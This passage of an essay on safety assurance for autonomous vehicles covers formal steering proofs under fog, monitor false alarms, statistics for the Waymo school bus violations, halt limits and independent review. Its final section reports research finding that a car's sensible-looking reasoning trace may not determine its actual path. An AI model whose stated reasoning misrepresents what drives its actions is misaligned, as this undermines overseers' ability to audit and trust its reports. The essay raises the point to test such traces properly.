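A model trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to inspect, because its own actions determine the data it trains on. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS by replacing the datasets with plans for training, internal testing and independent verification. The simulator must be relevant, accurate and complete, and the training plan must expose the model to the important situations often enough.

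One demonstration used a small simulated delivery vehicle with 48 range sensors, one obstacle to avoid and eight zones in which it shouldn't linger. The vehicle had to reach its destination on at least 60% of missions. The example shows how a safety case's documentation changes for reinforcement learning, but a city street has far more hazards and needs much stricter limits.

### Behaviour holds between and beyond the tested conditions

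A car can pass tests in clear weather and thick fog but still fail in thin fog. Testers can't drive in every density of fog, but Ghalan and colleagues tried to use a mathematical proof to cover the densities between those tested.

They trained four small networks in CARLA to steer from a camera image, two for a highway and two for a city road. On each road, one network learned only in clear conditions, and the other also learned in fog, at night and in low sun. The researchers then captured pairs of images from exactly the same positions along the road and blended them:

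image(s) = clear image + s × (foggy image − clear image).

The variable s sets the strength of the fog in the image, from 0 for clear to 1 for full strength. A program called CROWN uses the network's weights to calculate a range that the steering cannot leave for any s from 0 to 1. It works through the network layer by layer, enclosing each neuron's response between straight lines. The calculated range may be wider than the true one but never narrower, so if it fits within a safe limit, the steering is safe by that measure at every fog strength.

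The safe limit comes from the width of the lane. A centred car had 0.668 metres to spare on each side. If its steering is wrong by a small angle Δ, in radians, for T seconds, it drifts sideways by about

y = v²T²Δ / (2L),

where v is its speed and L the distance between its front and rear wheels. At 20 mph, with T set at 1.85 seconds, an error of only 0.84 degrees uses up the whole margin. Ghalan and colleagues compared this limit with the average steering change along the road, because brief errors in opposite directions cancel out.

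The calculation agreed with simulated driving in 10 of the 12 useful combinations of network, road and condition, and no network that passed the calculation left its lane. In the other two, the network drove safely through fog and at night on the city road, but the calculation showed that it could fail if the strength of the fog or darkness varied from place to place. Each calculation took a few minutes and covered far more cases than anyone could drive.

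The most interesting results came from the network trained only in clear conditions on the city road:

| Condition | Steering drift at full strength, as a share of the limit | Worst drift at any single strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 69% | 101%, at 41% strength |
| Low sun | 37% | 187%, at 60% strength |

Anyone who ran the calculation only at full strength would have passed this network in both conditions. But the network left its lane on every simulated drive at full strength, even though its calculated drift there was within the limit. A weakness at 41% strength can't explain those departures. Perhaps averaging over the whole road hid a local error big enough to push the car out of its lane. The method was right to fail the network, but apparently for the wrong reason, and the researchers have not yet run simulated drives at the intermediate strengths.

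The proof also covers only what its designers put into the equation. A blend of a clear image and a foggy one may not look like thin fog, and the researchers couldn't include rain because CARLA draws it partly at random. The calculation measures only the error that fog or darkness adds to a network's ordinary steering. One network that passed drifted 2.19 feet from the centre of its lane, which was the entire margin.

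The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons and controlled only the steering, at a constant 20 mph. Paterson and colleagues say that these proofs don't yet scale to many of the networks industry uses. For now, a company might use such a proof for a small stop-arm detector, but would need other evidence for the planner.

Testing beyond the expected conditions is useful too. The York team suggests increasing the fog until the detector no longer meets its target. The company must then show that fog doesn't get that thick where the car operates, or that the car will stop driving when it does.

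### The car recognises when it is out of its depth

In York's deployment stage, engineers record the model's assumptions about its surroundings and build monitors that detect when those assumptions fail. When one fails, the car needs a fallback, such as another component or a more cautious way of driving. Koopman makes a similar demand.

To test this claim, engineers could keep one type of hazard, such as flooding, out of the training data and then present it to the finished system. They would count how often the car proceeded when it should have stopped or asked for help. They would also have to count false alarms, which can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose one scene in 100,000 is beyond the car's ability, and a monitor flags 95% of those scenes and 0.1% of ordinary ones. In ten million scenes, it would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Staff who receive a hundred false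 alarms for every real one may stop checking them carefully.

The safety case needs separate evidence that the fallback is safe. On the flooded road and in the Cruise crash, the car detected that something was wrong but responded badly. Engineers therefore have to test what the car does after it detects a problem, including when a passenger, a pedestrian or another vehicle makes the usual response dangerous.

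### The car stops for a school bus and stays stopped

This claim needs a precise meaning before anyone can test it. When the law requires traffic to stop for a school bus, the car must stop short of it and must not pass until the lights stop flashing and the arm folds back. Slowing down, or stopping briefly and then driving on, counts as a failure.

Suppose the company claims that the car fails at fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses. By the 3/n rule, it needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure to support that claim with 95% confidence, or about 4,700 if there is one failure. The target is fairly weak, because at that rate a fleet that met 500 stopped buses a week would pass one illegally every two weeks.

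The count also means much less if the encounters are alike. Suppose the cars make 30 visits to each of 100 bus stops. If the outcome depends entirely on the stop, the 3,000 encounters amount to only 100 independent tests. Statisticians estimate the number of independent tests in cases between these extremes as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of encounters, m is the number of visits to each stop and ρ is how closely outcomes at the same stop resemble one another, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 encounters are worth about 770, which supports a failure rate below only about 1 in 250. If there are no failures, the company can't even estimate ρ from the results.

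The 3,000 encounters are evidence only about the software version that drove them. A new version can be worse, as Waymo's August 2025 release apparently was in one respect. The company can apply the old results to a new version only if it can show that the changes don't affect how the car behaves around buses. Replaying the old encounters in simulation helps, but the new version may fail in situations that the recordings don't contain.

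Targeted tests can cover the situations that ordinary driving rarely supplies. Waymo's recall papers, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, mention that a car could also set off because it seemed to be impeding "another priority vehicle", such as a public bus. A test with only one bus in it would miss that. Engineers could run each of these tests in closed-loop simulation and repeat a sample on a track with a real school bus:

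| What the engineers change | What might make the car set off too early |
|---|---|
| The arm stays out for several minutes | A feature that limits how long the car waits |
| A city bus waits behind the car | A feature that keeps the car out of its way |
| Human drivers pass the school bus | Learned imitation of other traffic |
| A lorry hides the arm halfway through the stop | Software that forgets what it can no longer detect |
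| A remote assistant wrongly answers "No" | A rule that the assistant's answer always wins |

Any early departure defeats the claim until engineers have explained it, however many ordinary encounters the car has handled correctly.

Remote assistants need their own tests. Hawkins and colleagues say that a safety case should account for human backup and for "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. A company could secretly mix staged school bus questions with real ones and measure how often assistants wrongly allow the car to proceed. The staged images must be as confusing as the ones that make cars request help. Supporting an error rate below 1 in 1,000 would again take about 3,000 questions without a mistake, spread across many assistants. If the company can't show this, the car should require a second opinion or wait.

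### A fix works and breaks nothing else

A sensible process for accepting a fix starts with a test that reproduces the failure in the old software. If the old version passes, the test doesn't contain the problem. The corrected version should then pass that test and variations that the engineers who wrote the fix have not seen. AMLAS likewise requires keeping verification data from developers.

The company also has to look for new failures, which a lower overall failure rate can hide. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 simulated scenes and the new one fails 60. The new version may have fixed 80 failures and introduced 40. Engineers should compare the versions scene by scene and explain every failure that occurs only in the new one, especially if a child is nearby.

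Even an unchanged network can behave differently on the car's computer. In the York example, the onboard computer needs a compressed version of the detector with less precise weights, so engineers repeat the verification tests on that hardware. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn that a supplier may also update a model outside its customer's control. A carmaker that builds on another company's driving model should therefore name the exact version in its safety case and treat any update as a change to the car.

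Results from the road provide the final check. Before Waymo's November 2025 update, Austin was reporting about 1.5 illegal passes a week. If the update had changed nothing, the chance of two school weeks without a pass would have been about 5%, so two such weeks would have been reasonable evidence that the update had some effect. Showing a 90% reduction would have taken about 20 weeks without a pass. Austin kept reporting passes after the update, which was enough to reject any claim that the problem was solved.

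Waymo's report of no citations since March 2026 is much better evidence, because it covers roughly 20 school weeks, although citations can miss violations.

### Monitoring has limits that trigger a halt

Before the cars go out, a company should decide how many failures it will tolerate. York's method includes monitors that compare the model's performance in use with its requirements, and periodic reviews of whether those requirements are still right. Lee and colleagues similarly want safety claims linked to live measurements, so that the safety case changes when the results do.

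For the school bus claim, suppose the fleet meets 500 stopped buses a week and the company has claimed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The company should then expect two illegal passes in four weeks. Suppose it agrees to halt if there are six in that time. If the claimed rate is correct, the fleet will still reach that limit by chance in about one four-week period in 60. If the true rate is five times worse, the fleet has about a 93% chance of reaching the limit in any four weeks. If the company's monitoring catches only half of the passes, the limit should be four detected passes.

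Six illegal passes may still be far too many to wait for, so a second rule could trigger a halt after a single pass with a child in the road. Instead of halting the whole service, the company could keep its cars away from school bus routes when the buses are running, as Waymo kept its cars away from roads likely to flood.

Austin shows what happens when no limit is agreed in advance. The school district thought its count justified keeping the cars off the road at those hours. Wilkins, in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, quotes the district's police chief telling CNN that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating". Both sides were judging the same events, but neither could point to a number that Waymo had accepted beforehand.

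Federal regulators did not act quickly enough to prevent repeat violations. In early December, NHTSA gave Waymo until 20 January to answer its questions about cars passing stopped school buses, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Two more Waymos passed buses in Austin the week before that deadline. With a limit in the safety case, Waymo could have restricted the cars without waiting for an investigation, provided someone at the company had the authority to enforce it.

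### Crash statistics or evidence from development

When Waymo announced the school bus recall, it also cited its low crash rates. NPR reported that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Supporters of outcome statistics argue that injuries matter most and that paperwork cannot substitute for preventing them.

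Supporters of process evidence reply that statistics arrive late and describe software that the company may already have replaced. Ghalan and colleagues cite Phil Koopman and Michael Wagner's 2018 argument that testing whole vehicles alone can't provide enough confidence. The school bus failures support this view, because the cars were breaking a basic traffic law while their overall crash record was excellent.

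Process evidence has its own weakness. Engineers have used AMLAS for emergency braking, a wildfire alert system and a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis. These uses show that engineers can apply the method, but not that it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that they still don't know how to define precise safety metrics for learned models or justify their data criteria on safety grounds.

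Crash statistics should be the main evidence for a claim that a service has been safer than human driving so far. They should count for much less when the claim is about the next release, a new city or behavior around children at a bus stop. A company shouldn't use good results on one claim to excuse bad results on another.

### Self-certification or independent review

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it investigates possible defects afterwards. Companies can therefore release improvements quickly, and their engineers understand the software best. But this system leaves each company to judge whether its own evidence is good enough.

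Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or an accredited third party check each safety case, including whether the evidence is authentic and whether the controls still work. A registry would keep the approved versions so reviewers could trace changes. Their worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, so it doesn't show whether reviewers could keep up with a robotaxi company's releases.

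Independent verification inside a company, as AMLAS requires, stops developers from tuning the model to the final test, but the same executives may still decide what counts as a pass. Outside reviewers would need more than a summary. A proof like Ghalan and colleagues' requires the network's weights, and checking the school bus claim requires the number of stopped buses as well as the number of failures. A company could provide the weights and counts in confidence.

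### Whether reasoning traces can count as evidence

Nvidia says people can audit its models' reasoning traces for safety. Yu and colleagues say that plain-language explanations help passengers understand what a car is doing and make them feel safer. But passengers' sense of safety doesn't show that the car is safe, and researchers have found in experiments that a sensible trace may not determine the car's path. Guan and colleagues still list the connection between language and action as an open problem in the field.

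Traces can be more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a car stops at a school bus and its trace reads "waiting for parked lorry", engineers learn that something may be wrong even though the car did the right thing, because it might drive on as soon as it judged the way past the lorry to be clear. They learn much less from a trace that correctly mentions the stop arm, because the car may actually have stopped for the brake lights of the vehicle ahead.

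A company that wants to use the trace as positive evidence should have to test the link between the trace and the car's path in the exact version it plans to release. Engineers could remove only the bus's stop arm and flashing lights and check whether both change. They would need to repeat this across many buses, streets and weather conditions. Even then, the trace would support a claim about why the car stops, but the company would still have to show that the car stays stopped.
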